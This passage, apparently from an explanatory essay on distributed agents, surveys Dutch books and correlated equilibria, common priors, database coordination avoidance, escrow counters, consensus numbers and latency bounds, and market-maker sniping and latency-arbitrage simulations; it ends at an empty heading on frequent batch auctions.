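Row and Column avoid a loss only if Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Column may have a reason to play Right, but that depends on Row making a mistake, and in that case the observer wins more from Row than Column wins from the observer.

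Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability. Imagine a mediator who draws an outcome at random from a known distribution *π* and privately tells each player only their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In symbols, for every player *i* and every pair of strategies *j* and *k*,

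Σ *π*(*j*, *s*₋ᵢ) [*u*ᵢ(*j*, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*k*, *s*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do.

The inequality means that every column of *G* has an average of zero or more under *π*, so *Gα* does too, whatever multipliers the observer picks. If *π* gave positive probability to an outcome in which the players lost, and they gained in no outcome, the average would be negative, contradicting this. Conversely, Nau and McCardle use a standard result about linear inequalities to show that if no distribution satisfies the inequality and gives the outcome positive probability, some multipliers make the players lose in that outcome and gain in none. They also prove that every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome, so a group that can agree on how to play can always avoid a loss.

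Another of their games, taken from Bernheim, is closer to the case of East and West because examining either player alone would reveal no mistake. Each player has two outer strategies and a middle one. Row plays Top expecting Right, Column plays Right expecting Bottom, Row plays Bottom expecting Left, and Column plays Left expecting Top. Each choice is the best reply to what the player expects. The observer still wins 3 if both players choose outer strategies and 1 if only one does. Both players have ordinary preferences and coherent beliefs, but each is betting on outguessing the other.

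Players with different information can still pass the test. In a version with private information, each player follows a fixed rule for what to do given what they have seen. The rules pass if a single probability distribution makes each player's rule the best one given what that player knows and how the others behave. The observer in this version has to set the multipliers without knowing what has happened, whereas the outsider who bought from West had already seen East's bid.

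The test also fails to detect the double claim, in which two offices each pay 100 from a purse of 100. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) assumes that if players accept two gambles separately, the group accepts them together, and justifies this for transactions too small to affect one another. The assumption is false when either payment would empty the purse. Testing for joint coherence can reveal faults in the prices at which parts trade, but an agent whose parts agree on every price can still overspend.

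In principle, separate records of each part's behavior can be enough for an outsider to find a way to exploit the agent. Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick (2026), in *In Search of Lost Correlation*, consider an observer who knows the payoffs and how often each player takes each action, but not which actions occur together. They prove that the frequencies fit some correlated equilibrium exactly when the observer cannot design a set of recommendations and fees that makes a profit on average.

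In their example, both players get 9 if they play Top and Left, 1 if they play Bottom and Middle, and nothing otherwise. Row plays Top and Bottom half the time each. Column plays Left a quarter of the time and Middle three quarters. Middle is worth playing only if Row plays Bottom at least 90% of the times Column plays Middle. But even if Column played Middle every time Row played Bottom, Row would play Bottom only two thirds of the times Column played Middle.

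The observer charges Column 9 for advice to switch from Middle to Left, and pays Row 10 whenever Row plays Bottom. If Row plays Top, the switch gains Column 9, which covers the fee. If Row plays Bottom, the switch costs Column 1 on top of the fee of 9, and the payment to Row covers both. The players therefore lose nothing by accepting, provided they can compensate each other. The observer makes an average of

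¾ × 9 − ½ × 10 = 1.75

This is weaker than a Dutch book, since the observer can lose on any one round.

### Common priors and agreeable bets

People have a common prior if they could all have reached their current beliefs by updating the same starting probabilities, each on their own evidence. In *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, Samet (1998) gives a short proof that, with finitely many possible states, a common prior exists exactly when there is no agreeable bet. A bet here is a set of payments among the participants that add up to zero in every state. It is agreeable if every participant expects to gain from it in every state, which makes it always common knowledge that they all expect to gain. Samet credits an earlier proof to Stephen Morris. Morris (2024) presents the result as the converse of Sebenius and Geanakoplos's 1983 theorem that risk-neutral people with a common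 prior will not bet against each other.

The proof for two people is geometric. The starting probabilities that fit each person's beliefs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. If the two sets don't overlap, a flat surface can separate them, and the numbers that define the surface also give the payments of an agreeable bet.

The married couple have no common prior, since he thinks rain is 25 percent likely, she thinks it is 50 percent likely, and neither has private evidence. A ticket that pays $8 if it rains is therefore worth $2 to him and $4 to her. If she bought it from him for $3, each would expect to gain $1. A bookmaker can instead buy the ticket from him for $2.50 and sell it to her for $3.50. Each spouse still expects to gain 50 cents, and the bookmaker keeps $1.

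The two offices can have a common prior and still lose money. Suppose both initially think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the price will rise from 100 to 110. East then sees whether it has risen, but West doesn't, so West values the good at 101. If the price hasn't risen, East won't pay more than 100 and West won't accept less than 101. So, as the theorem requires, no price suits both offices in every state.

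If the price has risen, East would be willing to buy at 105 and West would be willing to sell at 105. But if West learned that East was the buyer, it would realize that the price had risen and withdraw the offer. The outsider makes the trade possible by acting as an intermediary, so that West never learns who wants the good.

"Inconsistency between parts" therefore covers two problems. Parts with different priors can lose to a bookmaker who knows no more than they do, and they may keep losing even after sharing every fact. If the parts have a common prior, they can still lose to someone who has seen more than the stale part has.

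Suppose the parts share a common prior, and every trade has an expected value of zero or more for the part that makes it, given everything that part knows and the fact that someone wants to trade. Then the purse at least breaks even on average over the prior, so it cannot lose in every state. A part can break this condition by forgetting that the customer's arrival is evidence, which was also the mistake in the plan for the hat players to volunteer. For example, West values the good at 101 overall, but if only people who have seen the price rise come to buy, West should value it at 110 whenever someone asks.

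Very small differences between priors may not be worth exploiting. *Almost Common Priors* considers players whose beliefs are within about one part in a billion of having a common prior. A bet between them might need to put billions of dollars at stake in some states for it to be common knowledge that every player expects to gain more than a few pennies.

### When the parts ought to agree

A possible loss doesn't by itself prove that the parts should agree. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a Dutch book is only one of many sequences of decisions a group might face, and the same credences might do well enough in others to make up for the loss. His *Should we agree?* therefore weights every decision the members might face by how likely they are to face it. Under natural assumptions about those weights, if no single probability function fits all the members' credences, there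 are alternative credences that do fit together and give the group a higher total expected payoff whatever happens.

The couple can illustrate this without a cunning bookmaker. Suppose each spouse can buy a ticket that pays $64 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $64, and buys if the price is below their own valuation. The husband buys below $16 and the wife below $32. If both had a credence of 37.5 percent, both would buy below $24. Averaged over the possible prices, the results are:

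| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Credences of 25% and 50% | 14 + 24 = 38 | −2 − 8 = −10 |
| Both at 37.5% | 19.5 + 19.5 = 39 | −4.5 − 4.5 = −9 |

Agreement makes them $1 better off on average in either kind of weather.

In a later post in the series (2022), Pettigrew, much like Easwaran and Stern, limits the norm to groups that have the means to agree. If a group could build a line of communication for less than it would gain from agreeing, then by the same argument it should build one.

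The later post also describes what a group should do when its members can agree beforehand but cannot talk once evidence arrives. In its example, Ada will see one coin toss and Baz another. Pettigrew shows that they do better by starting with the same prior and each updating on their own evidence, even though they will then disagree, than by ignoring their evidence to avoid disagreement. Suppose the same kind of $64 ticket is now on Ada's coin landing heads. If Ada ignores what she saw and stays at 50 percent, she averages a gain of $24 on heads and a loss of $8 on tails. If she uses it, she averages a gain of $32 on heads and loses nothing on tails, which is $8 better either way.

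East is in Ada's position. It could remove the gap between the offices by going back to the old price until West has heard the news. Nobody could then buy from one office and sell to the other at a profit, but both offices would be selling a good worth 110 for 100.

### Whether the agent simply has inconsistent preferences

A skeptic could say that there is only one defect here. The agent as a whole sold a unit for 100 and bought one for 109. Someone who saw only its accounts could infer that it prefers 100 in cash to the unit, the unit to 109 in cash, and 109 in cash to 100, which is a cycle like the professor's.

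Nau and McCardle's 1991 paper gives this reading some formal support. It shows that an outsider can treat a market as a single "representative agent" that accepts any combination of trades its members accept. Each member's buying and selling prices are acceptable under a range of probabilities, and the outsider has no arbitrage exactly when all these ranges share at least one point. The same test on the two offices' prices gives ranges of 109 to 110 for East and 99 to 100 for West, which don't overlap. West could close the gap without receiving any news by raising its selling price to 109, but its ordinary customers would then pay 9 more.

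The two defects look the same in the accounts at the moment of the trade, but they differ over time. Once the news arrives, West sells at 110, and the outsider can't profit from the same trade until the price changes again. The dean needs no new event, because the professor who has paid $60 to get back to contract A is as willing to swap as before.

This difference doesn't guarantee that staleness costs less. The outsider can trade repeatedly inside the staleness window, and if prices never stop moving, another window soon opens. But West's losses depend on how often things change and how long the news takes to arrive, whereas faster messages wouldn't reduce the professor's losses.

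The two defects also need different repairs. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that an agent that escapes a money pump by giving up its cyclic preferences has not shown that those preferences were rational. West, by contrast, gives up nothing it wants when it changes its price. Nor does buying something back for more than it was sold for prove cyclic preferences, since a person without them might sell shares in the morning and buy them back at a higher price after good news.

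The skeptic is right that the classical money pump also depends on separate decisions. Rabinowicz argues that a logically competent agent with cyclic preferences loses money only if it makes its decisions one at a time. If it chose among whole packages of decisions, it would see that paying $20 to keep A is worse than keeping A for free. On this view, coherent preferences and beliefs are safeguards for an agent that finds that deciding everything together is too difficult or takes too much effort. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the related idea that an agent can rationally escape the pump by making a plan and sticking to it.

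If Rabinowicz is right, distance matters even for the professor's kind of loss. Offices that cannot consult each other in time have to decide separately or follow a plan made in advance, so they need transitive preferences and a common prior more than a mind in one place does. But these safeguards protect them only from an outsider who knows no more than they do, and while the window is open, the outsider knows more than West.

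## Proofs about which decisions need coordination and how long it takes

West could protect itself by checking with East before every trade, but every customer would then have to wait. Database designers face the same choice, and computer scientists have proved which operations a replica can safely carry out alone and how long some of the others must take.

### Invariant confluence

*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) starts with an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as a balance never falling below zero. Each replica handles requests using its own copy of the data and accepts only those that leave that copy satisfying the invariant. Replicas later exchange their changes and merge them by a fixed rule.

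Suppose two replicas start from the same valid state and pass only through valid states to reach *S*₁ and *S*₂. The operations they used are invariant confluent if the merged state, *S*₁ ⊔ *S*₂, always satisfies the invariant.

Deposits meet this condition and withdrawals don't. Let the two offices' purse hold 100, let the invariant be that the balance never falls below zero, and let the merge rule add up both offices' changes:

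| | East's copy | West's copy | Merged balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| East takes in 30, West takes in 50 | 130 | 150 | 180 |
| Each office pays out 60 | 40 | 40 | −20 |
| Each office pays out 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Every balance in the two middle columns is valid, so neither office has any reason to refuse. The last row is the double claim.

Bailis and colleagues prove that replicas can preserve an invariant without coordination if and only if their operations are invariant confluent. If the operations have this property, each replica can check its own copy, answer at once and merge later. If they lack it, two valid states can merge into an invalid one. If a broken link separates two replicas just before the operations that lead to those states, neither can detect whether the other has accepted anything. Refusing would turn away a harmless request if the other had accepted nothing, so both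 accept, and the merged state breaks the invariant. To prevent this, the system must make someone wait, refuse some harmless requests, or leave the copies unmerged forever.

Whether an operation is safe depends on the invariant. If the agent wanted to keep its balance below a ceiling, withdrawals would be safe and deposits would not, since two offices could accept deposits that each fit under the ceiling but together exceed it.

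The merge rule also matters. A common rule keeps only the latest write and discards the other. After the double claim both copies show 0, so this rule gives a merged balance of 0, which is valid even though the agent has paid out 200. Bailis and colleagues warn that the analysis protects only the invariants somebody has specified. It also can't help if the record no longer accounts for the money.

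The double claim also breaks a second invariant, that the agent pays each claim only once. If the purse held 1,000, it could cover both copies of the claim, but the agent would still have paid 100 too much. Bailis and colleagues discuss a similar problem with identity numbers. If two servers each register a new employee under the number 5, their records will conflict when merged. Giving each server its own range of numbers prevents this without any coordination between them. The offices could divide claims in the same way, for example with East paying only odd-numbered claims and West only even-numbered ones. Each office could then spot a duplicate from its own records, but a customer with an odd-numbered claim would have to deal with East.

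Much ordinary business needs little coordination. Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database test modeled on a wholesale supplier, and found that ten of its twelve invariants can be maintained without it. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. A prototype that coordinated only where necessary handled over 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, about 25 times the previous best result.

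Operations that need coordination can be slow over long distances. If conflicting operations must take turns and each takes *t* seconds, at most 1/*t* can finish per second. Bailis and colleagues put the worst-case delay on Earth at about 75 milliseconds, which allows about 13 per second. An agent that consulted all its parts about every payment could therefore make only a few payments per second from any one purse.

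### Escrow and bounded counters

Withdrawals become safe if the parts divide the money in advance. O'Neil (1986) introduced the idea in *The Escrow Transactional Method* to let many slow transactions use the same record without locking each other out. The system sets aside the amount each transaction might need and tracks the lowest and highest values the record could end up with.

In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 units. One order reserves 50, so the final stock could be as low as 50. A second order reserves 20 on condition that at least 30 remain, which is allowed because exactly 30 would remain if both orders went ahead. The first customer then asks for 20 more. That could leave only 10 units, which would break the second order's condition, so the system refuses. The second order later falls through, which means the warehouse could have supplied the extra 20. The method never reserves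 the same unit twice, but it sometimes refuses a request that it could have met.

O'Neil compares this to a company about to do business on several continents over unreliable communication lines. The company would put the necessary funds in a separate escrow account rather than freeze its whole bank account until the deal was complete. That way, if a hurricane or a revolution cut off one of the sites, only the funds in escrow would be out of reach.

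Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) turned escrow into a data structure for replicas, the bounded counter, in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*. Suppose a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. The replicas then have 30 "rights" to subtract 1 between them, and three replicas might take 10 each. Subtracting uses up rights, adding creates new ones, and a replica can transfer its rights to another. If no replica uses more rights than it has, the counter can't fall below 10, no matter how out of date each replica's information about the others is.

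Each replica keeps a table of the rights that every replica has created, given away and used, but only replica *i* may change the row for replica *i*. Its own row is therefore always current, and the only change to its rights that it can have missed is a transfer from another replica. Stale state can make a replica undercount its rights but never overcount them.

Balegas and colleagues give an example in which the first replica starts with all 30 rights, gives 10 to each of the other two and uses 5. The second creates 1 and uses 4, and the third uses 2.

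| | Created | Received | Given away | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replica | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Second replica | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third replica | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The counter now stands at 30, so the system as a whole could subtract another 20. But no single replica can subtract 9, because none has more than 8 left.

The two offices would face the same drawback if they divided their purse of 100 equally. If the outsider presents a claim for 100 at each office, neither can pay it alone, and the total they can pay without consulting each other is 100 instead of 200. But if an honest customer comes to West with a claim for 60, West has to refuse it or ask East for another 10, even though the purse could cover the claim. This gets worse with more offices, because an office with one of *n* equal shares of a purse *P* can pay only *P*/*n* by itself. Bailis and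 colleagues give the example of $100 divided among five servers, which can each dispense $20.

Moving shares in advance reduces the number of refusals. In the system that Balegas and colleagues built, a replica that is running low asks a better-supplied one for half the difference between their shares, and no replica gives away more than half of its shares per request. They tested it in three Amazon data centers in the United States and Europe, where a message and its reply took between about 80 and 160 milliseconds. Most subtractions were fast, but a few had to wait for shares from elsewhere, and this happened more often as the counter approached its limit. When they compared several designs with a counter that started at 6,000, only the weakly consistent one went past the limit, and it overshot further when more clients were using it.

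An adversary could still exhaust West's share by presenting valid claims there. The agent would owe that money anyway, but West's other customers would have to wait or leave.

Teams of AI agents can use the same protection. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a protocol that gives each agent an exclusive share of a common budget in advance, because money spent by one agent is no longer available to the others. The protocol also records which agent delegated the money and on what authority.

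### Accounts with one owner and accounts with several

Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency (Extended Version)* that a payment system without a central bank can prevent double spending without getting its participants to agree on a single order for all transfers, as long as each account has only one owner. Bitcoin relies on such an agreement, and many designers had assumed that every payment system without a central bank must do the same.

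In the problem computer scientists call consensus, several processes each propose a value, and all those that keep running must settle on the same one. If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one process may crash, no deterministic method can guarantee success.

The consensus number of a shared object is the largest number of processes that can reach consensus using a wait-free method, objects of that type and ordinary read-write memory. *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (2026) defines a method as wait-free if every correct process finishes in a finite number of steps whatever the others do. An object with consensus number 1 lets no more processes reach consensus than ordinary memory does alone.

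Guerraoui and colleagues show that a payment system in which each account has one owner has consensus number 1. Before paying, the owner calculates the account's balance from the record of all transfers and checks that it is large enough. The record may be slightly out of date by the time the owner pays, but nobody else can take money out of the account, so the owner can only have missed incoming transfers. If the owner saw a balance of 100 and 20 has arrived since, paying 100 is still safe. Bounded counters are safe for the same reason.

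An account with several owners is different, because one owner may have missed a withdrawal by another. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that if *k* processes can spend from the same account, the payment system has consensus number *k*. Part of the proof shows how the *k* owners could use such an account to reach consensus:

1. Each owner writes down its proposal where the others can read it.
2. The account starts with a balance of 2*k*, and owner number *p* tries to withdraw 2*k* − *p*.
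3. Any two of these withdrawals add up to at least 2*k* + 1, which is more than the account holds, so only the first one succeeds.
4. The balance left is 2*k* − (2*k* − *p*) = *p*, the number of the owner who succeeded. Everyone reads it and adopts that owner's proposal.

For instance, two owners might share an account that holds 4, with the first trying to withdraw 3 and the second 2. If 1 is left, the first owner has won, and if 2 is left, the second has. A shared account that never pays out more than it holds therefore gives its owners a way to reach consensus, so building one must be at least as hard as reaching consensus. The other half of the proof shows that it is no harder, because owners who can reach consensus repeatedly can use it to order their withdrawals one at a time.

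An account that all of an agent's parts can spend from is this harder kind, with many owners. If a thousand parts can each commit its money without asking the others, preventing every overdraft is as hard as getting all thousand to agree. Escrow divides the money into a thousand accounts with one owner each. A part with money to spare can send some to a part that needs it, and this doesn't require consensus either, because it is an ordinary transfer from a single-owner account.

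Guerraoui and colleagues also describe a version for processes that communicate by message and may be malicious. The owner numbers each transfer and broadcasts it so that all honest participants receive that owner's transfers in the same order. An owner who sends two conflicting transfers with the same number may block their own account but can't spend the money twice. In early tests with up to 100 processes, this version handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments per second as a system based on consensus. A recipient far away still can't rely on a payment before the broadcast arrives.

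If an account has several owners, only those owners need to agree on the order of its withdrawals, and everyone else can carry on without them. The owners can use any method to agree. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) notes that two people who share an account could settle a conflict with a phone call. This would suit the married couple with the joint account, but a call would take too long to connect for two offices with only milliseconds to decide.

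### Lower bounds on reading and writing

Consensus numbers show which objects are hard to share, but they don't measure how long a customer must wait. Attiya and Welch (1994), in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, calculate this wait for several kinds of shared record, counting only the time messages take and ignoring local computing time. Let *D* be the longest time a message between two offices can take. If the offices are a distance *d* apart, *D* is at least *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light.

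Some of their results concern sequential consistency, a guarantee slightly weaker than linearizability. All operations must fit into one order that keeps each office's operations in sequence, but operations at different offices don't have to appear in the order they happened in. Any minimum delay that sequential consistency requires therefore applies to linearizability too.

The best-known bound is

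time to read + time to write ≥ *D*

Attiya and Welch credit this bound to Sandberg and Lipton (1988), whose paper *PRAM* proposed a faster kind of shared memory that was allowed to become inconsistent. The bound holds even if the offices have perfectly synchronized clocks and every message takes exactly *D*.

The double claim illustrates the proof. Suppose that before paying a claim, each office writes a notice in the shared record, then looks for a notice from the other office and pays only if it finds none. Copies of the claim arrive at both offices at the same moment. If writing and reading together take less than *D*, both offices finish before any message about the other's notice can arrive. Each office therefore finds no notice, just as if the other had done nothing, and both pay.

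But no single order of these four operations could produce that result. Whichever office reads last does so after both have written their notices, so it should have found one. A record that meets the guarantee must therefore take at least *D* for a write and a read together. Between New York and Tokyo, that is at least 36.2 milliseconds.

Designers can choose which operation to slow down. Attiya and Welch describe a method that makes reading instant if clocks are perfect and delays are constant. An office changes the record by sending the change to everyone and waiting for *D*, and then all the copies change at the same moment. In another method, writing is instant and readers wait. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that this choice lets a system suit its users' needs. An agent that consults a record often but seldom changes it would presumably want fast reads.

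Withdrawals allow less choice. In Herlihy and Wing's example of a bad history, two processes each remove the same item from a queue. Attiya and Welch prove that preventing this requires removal to take at least *D* in the worst case, even with perfect clocks. Suppose removal always took less than *D*. West puts one item into an empty queue, and East keeps trying to remove an item until it succeeds. If West had tried instead of East when East began its successful attempt, West would have got the item. If both try at that moment, each attempt ends before word of the other arrives, so each goes as it would have gone alone, and both offices get the item.

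If that item is the money in the purse, this is the double claim again. But adding an item to the queue can be instant, just as deposits were safe without coordination.

The bound applies to the slowest case. The agent could keep its whole purse in East, where payments would be instant, but West would have to send a request and wait for the reply. Escrow likewise makes most payments instant, but customers whose claims exceed an office's share have to wait. With perfect clocks and constant delays, Attiya and Welch's method can also make every removal take exactly *D*, half of a round trip. An office announces the removal and waits for *D*, by which time it has received every earlier request. If the clocks are not synchronized, their method for sequential consistency can take up to 2*D*.

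Imperfect clocks make linearizability slower than sequential consistency. Suppose a message can take any time between *D* − *u* and *D*, so *u* is the uncertainty in the delay. Attiya and Welch show that if enough offices share the record, linearizability then requires at least *u*/2 for a write and at least *u*/4 for a read in the worst case. Sequential consistency allows either reads or writes, but not both, to be instant. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Mavronicolas and Roth later raised the lower bound for reads to *u*/2.

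The proof shifts events in time in a way that no one can detect. Suppose writes take less than *u*/2. East writes 1 at time 0, West writes 2 at time *u*/2, and a third office reads the record at time *u* and correctly gets 2. Let messages take *D* from East to West, *D* − *u* from West to East, and *D* − *u*/2 between all other pairs of offices.

Now suppose everything at East happens *u*/2 later and everything at West happens *u*/2 earlier, with their clocks adjusted to match. Messages from East to West now take *D* − *u* and those from West to East take *D*. All other delays stay within the permitted range. Every office sees the same events at the same readings on its own clock, so it behaves as before, and the third office still reads 2. But East's write now comes after West's, so the right answer is 1. The proof for reads is similar. Two offices take turns reading while a third writes,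 and shifting one reader's events earlier makes that reader see the new value before the other sees the old one.

Better clocks and steadier connections can shrink *u*, in principle to zero, but *D* can never fall below *d*/*c*. Entanglement doesn't lower this limit, because it can't carry what one server has seen to another. *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy* (Ding and Jiang, 2024) describes how entangled particles can correlate two traders' decisions in ways that are otherwise impossible without communication, and *Quantum Telepathy* (2026) applies this to servers at the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ, which are 188 microseconds apart at the speed of light.

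### Prices that change outside the agent

These protections work better against the double claim than against the stale quote. An office can delay a payment until the other office has heard about it, keeping the money in the purse until then, but it can't delay a price rise on an outside market. Bailis and colleagues note that guaranteeing up-to-date information always requires coordination.

Escrow can at least limit the loss. Suppose West may sell only five units before it next hears from East. Its price will still be wrong until then, but an outsider who makes 9 on each unit by reselling it to East can take at most 45 from the agent in that time.

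## Models and simulations of trading on stale quotes

Besides capping its sales, West could charge every customer a little more to cover its losses, as firms that quote prices on stock exchanges do. Economists have modeled how much these firms need to charge.

### How a quote becomes stale

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Cohen and Szpruch (2011), in *A limit order book model for latency arbitrage*, describe two basic kinds of order. A limit order specifies a price and stays in the book until someone accepts it, while a market order trades immediately at the best price available. The bid is the highest price anyone in the book will pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the spread is the gap between them.

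A market maker is a firm that keeps offers open to both buy and sell, and makes its money from the spread between the two prices. Suppose a share is worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to buy one at $99.99 and sell one at $100.01.

1. An investor buys at $100.01, so the market maker earns 1 cent more than the share is worth. It earns another cent when someone sells to it at $99.99.
2. News comes out that makes the share worth $100.11. The offer to sell at $100.01 is still in the book, and it is now 10 cents too cheap.
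3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, other trading firms send orders to buy.
4. The exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time. If it reaches the cancellation first, nobody trades. If it reaches a buy order first, whoever sent it pays $100.01 for a share worth $100.11.

Traders call the last outcome sniping. Unlike West, the market maker has heard the news, but its old offer stays in the book until the exchange processes the cancellation.

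### The break-even spread

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) modeled this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Investors arrive at random, on average *a* per hour, and each buys or sells one share at the quoted price. Public news arrives *b* times per hour and moves the share's value up or down by *J*. *N* trading firms all see the news at the same instant and react equally fast. One of them quotes prices, and the others try to snipe its stale quotes.

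Let *h* be half the spread, which is what the quoting firm earns from each investor. A successful sniper gains *J* − *h*. After each piece of news, *N* messages reach the exchange together, one of them the cancellation, and the exchange processes them in random order. The cancellation therefore comes first only one time in *N*, and the quoting firm's hourly profit is

*ah* − *b*(*J* − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N*

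Each sniper wins one race in *N*, so its hourly profit is

*b*(*J* − *h*)/*N*

Any firm can switch from one role to the other, so in equilibrium the two profits must be equal. That gives

*ah* = *b*(*J* − *h*)

The revenue from investors equals the total gain available from sniping, so *h* = *bJ*/(*a* + *b*). If the news moves the price by varying amounts, *J* − *h* becomes the average amount by which a move exceeds *h*, counting moves smaller than *h* as zero.

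Suppose 100 investors arrive per hour, and news moves the price by 11 cents ten times per hour. Then *h* is 10 × 11 / 110 = 1 cent, as in the example above. With five firms, the hourly results in cents for this and two other values of *h* are:

| Half the spread | Revenue from investors | Total gain available from sniping | Quoting firm's profit | Each sniper's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 105 | −34 | 21 |
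| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 90 | 128 | 18 |

At half a cent, the quoting firm would earn more by sniping. At 2 cents, the snipers would undercut the firm to take over the quoting.

Adverse selection usually comes from customers who know something the seller doesn't, but in this model all five firms are equally fast and read the same public news at the same time. The market maker still loses four races out of five, because its one cancellation competes with four buy orders and the exchange processes them one by one. Giving every firm a faster computer would change nothing. Adding firms would make the market maker lose more often but wouldn't change the break-even spread.

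Firms pay for speed anyway, because a slow firm does worse. A slow market maker with the same 1-cent margin would lose every race, hand over the whole 100 cents and make nothing. If being fast costs 5 cents an hour, firms have a reason to join until there are 20 of them. Each then earns only what it spends on speed, so the race uses up all of the investors' payments.

A part that quotes stale prices therefore need not run out of money. Suppose nine ordinary customers trade with West for each price jump of 10 that West doesn't know about. With a margin of 1, West earns 9 from those customers, which covers the 9 it loses when someone pays 101 for a good worth 110. If jumps were as common as ordinary customers, the margin would have to be 5. The model assumes that investors keep coming at the same rate whatever they have to pay, but West's customers might not. West also needs a larger margin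 when it offers more units, since a sniper takes all of them at the old price while an ordinary customer may want only one.

### Two exchanges and a delayed feed

This model has only one exchange. Wah and Wellman (2016), in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, simulated two exchanges linked by a delayed price feed. American exchanges send their best bids and asks to a central processor, which combines them into one public feed. Traders who rely on this feed see prices on other exchanges slightly late, while those with direct connections can work out the combined prices sooner.

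In the simulation, ordinary traders see their own exchange immediately but see the other only through the feed, after a delay. An order stays on the trader's own exchange unless the feed shows that it could trade immediately at a better price on the other. An arbitrageur sees both exchanges without delay. Whenever the bid on one is more than about 0.1 percent above the ask on the other, the arbitrageur buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one.

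Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) and describe its ordinary traders in detail. Each trader knows the security's current underlying value, which fluctuates around 100,000, and has private reasons to want more or less of it. A trader arrives at random times, cancels its old order, chooses with equal probability whether to buy or sell, and picks a price that would give it a gain drawn at random from a set range. Wah and Wellman let the traders choose among 11 versions of this strategy and looked for an equilibrium in each setting. They then ran each setting 50,000 times, in three environments with 24, 58 or 238 traders.

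The main measure is the traders' total gain from trade, based on what the security is worth to each of them. In the environment with 24 traders and a feed delay of 100 time steps, their total gain averaged 10,373 without the arbitrageur and 5,919 with it. The arbitrageur made 3,487, so the combined gain of the traders and the arbitrageur was 967 lower than the traders' gain without it. The published figures cover 13 settings with a delay and an arbitrageur, and in 12 of them the combined gain was lower than without the arbitrageur.

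Surprisingly, an arbitrageur who brings buyers and sellers together can reduce the total gains from trade. Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) explained why in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, about an earlier version of the simulation. A continuous market completes any match immediately, even if a better one is about to arrive. Suppose a buyer on one exchange will pay 110, and a seller who wants at least 101 arrives on the other. The feed is late, so they miss each other. A seller who wants 90 then reaches the first exchange and trades with the buyer, for a combined gain of 20. A second buyer, who will pay only 99, finds nobody to trade with.

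An arbitrageur would have connected the first buyer and the first seller immediately, for a gain of 9 including its own profit. The seller who wants 90 would then have traded with the buyer who will pay 99, for another 9 and a total of 18 instead of 20. A little separation between exchanges can prevent such poor matches, but the arbitrageur causes them again by linking the exchanges.

The earlier version let each trader act only once. Duffin and Cartlidge rebuilt it in 2018 and found the same pattern in total gains but different numbers. When they replaced the traders with slightly smarter ones that adjust their prices, latency arbitrage became good for the market.

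### What the replication confirmed

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues ran each setting of the 2016 simulation 500,000 times. They first built it from the published description alone. With one exchange, the traders' average gains matched the original results in all three environments. With two exchanges, they didn't match, and most of the differences were much larger when the feed was delayed.

They then tried a program that the original research group had released with a later study. It didn't reproduce the 2016 figures either, even with one exchange, but it showed how the group had programmed a rule that the 2016 paper describes in two sentences. Before posting an offer, a trader checks whether an existing quote would give it enough of the gain it is asking for, and if so, it takes the quote.

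In Ratliff-Crain and colleagues' own reading, the trader checks both its exchange and the feed, then offers exactly the quoted price. In the released program, it checks only its own exchange and offers the full amount the security is worth to it, expecting to trade at the better quoted price. If a stale feed then sends the order to the other exchange, where the better quote is gone, the trader may trade at a price that leaves it no gain.

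Using the program's rule in their own version brought the results much closer to the originals. The traders' gains now also matched with two exchanges and no delay, although in one environment only by a looser test. The ranking of total gains was the same in nearly every setting. None of the numbers matched when there was a delay. For 24 traders and a delay of 100 steps, the average gains were:

| | One exchange | Two exchanges | Traders, with arbitrageur | Arbitrageur | Total, with arbitrageur |
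|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,383 | 10,373 | 5,919 | 3,487 | 9,406 |
| Rebuilt, program's rule | 10,425 | 10,165 | 4,886 | 4,279 | 9,165 |
| Rebuilt, own reading | 10,425 | 12,353 | 11,087 | 477 | 11,565 |

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues largely reproduced the finding that the arbitrageur does harm. Under either version of the rule, adding an arbitrageur to a market with two exchanges lowered the total in 11 of the 13 settings. They did not reproduce Wah and Wellman's finding that the arbitrageur defeats the benefit of splitting a market. Under their own reading of the rule, two exchanges with an arbitrageur usually did better than one exchange. However, they took the mix of strategies from the original paper, and traders who followed the rule differently might have settled on another mix.

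To apply the last two rows to a distributed agent, suppose the 24 traders shared a purse. When the arbitrageur arrived, the purse would lose 5,279 under the program's rule and 1,265 under the other. The delay and the mix of strategies are the same in both cases. The larger loss comes from traders that commit to an extreme price and rely on the stale feed to route the order to the right place.

### Frequent batch auctions

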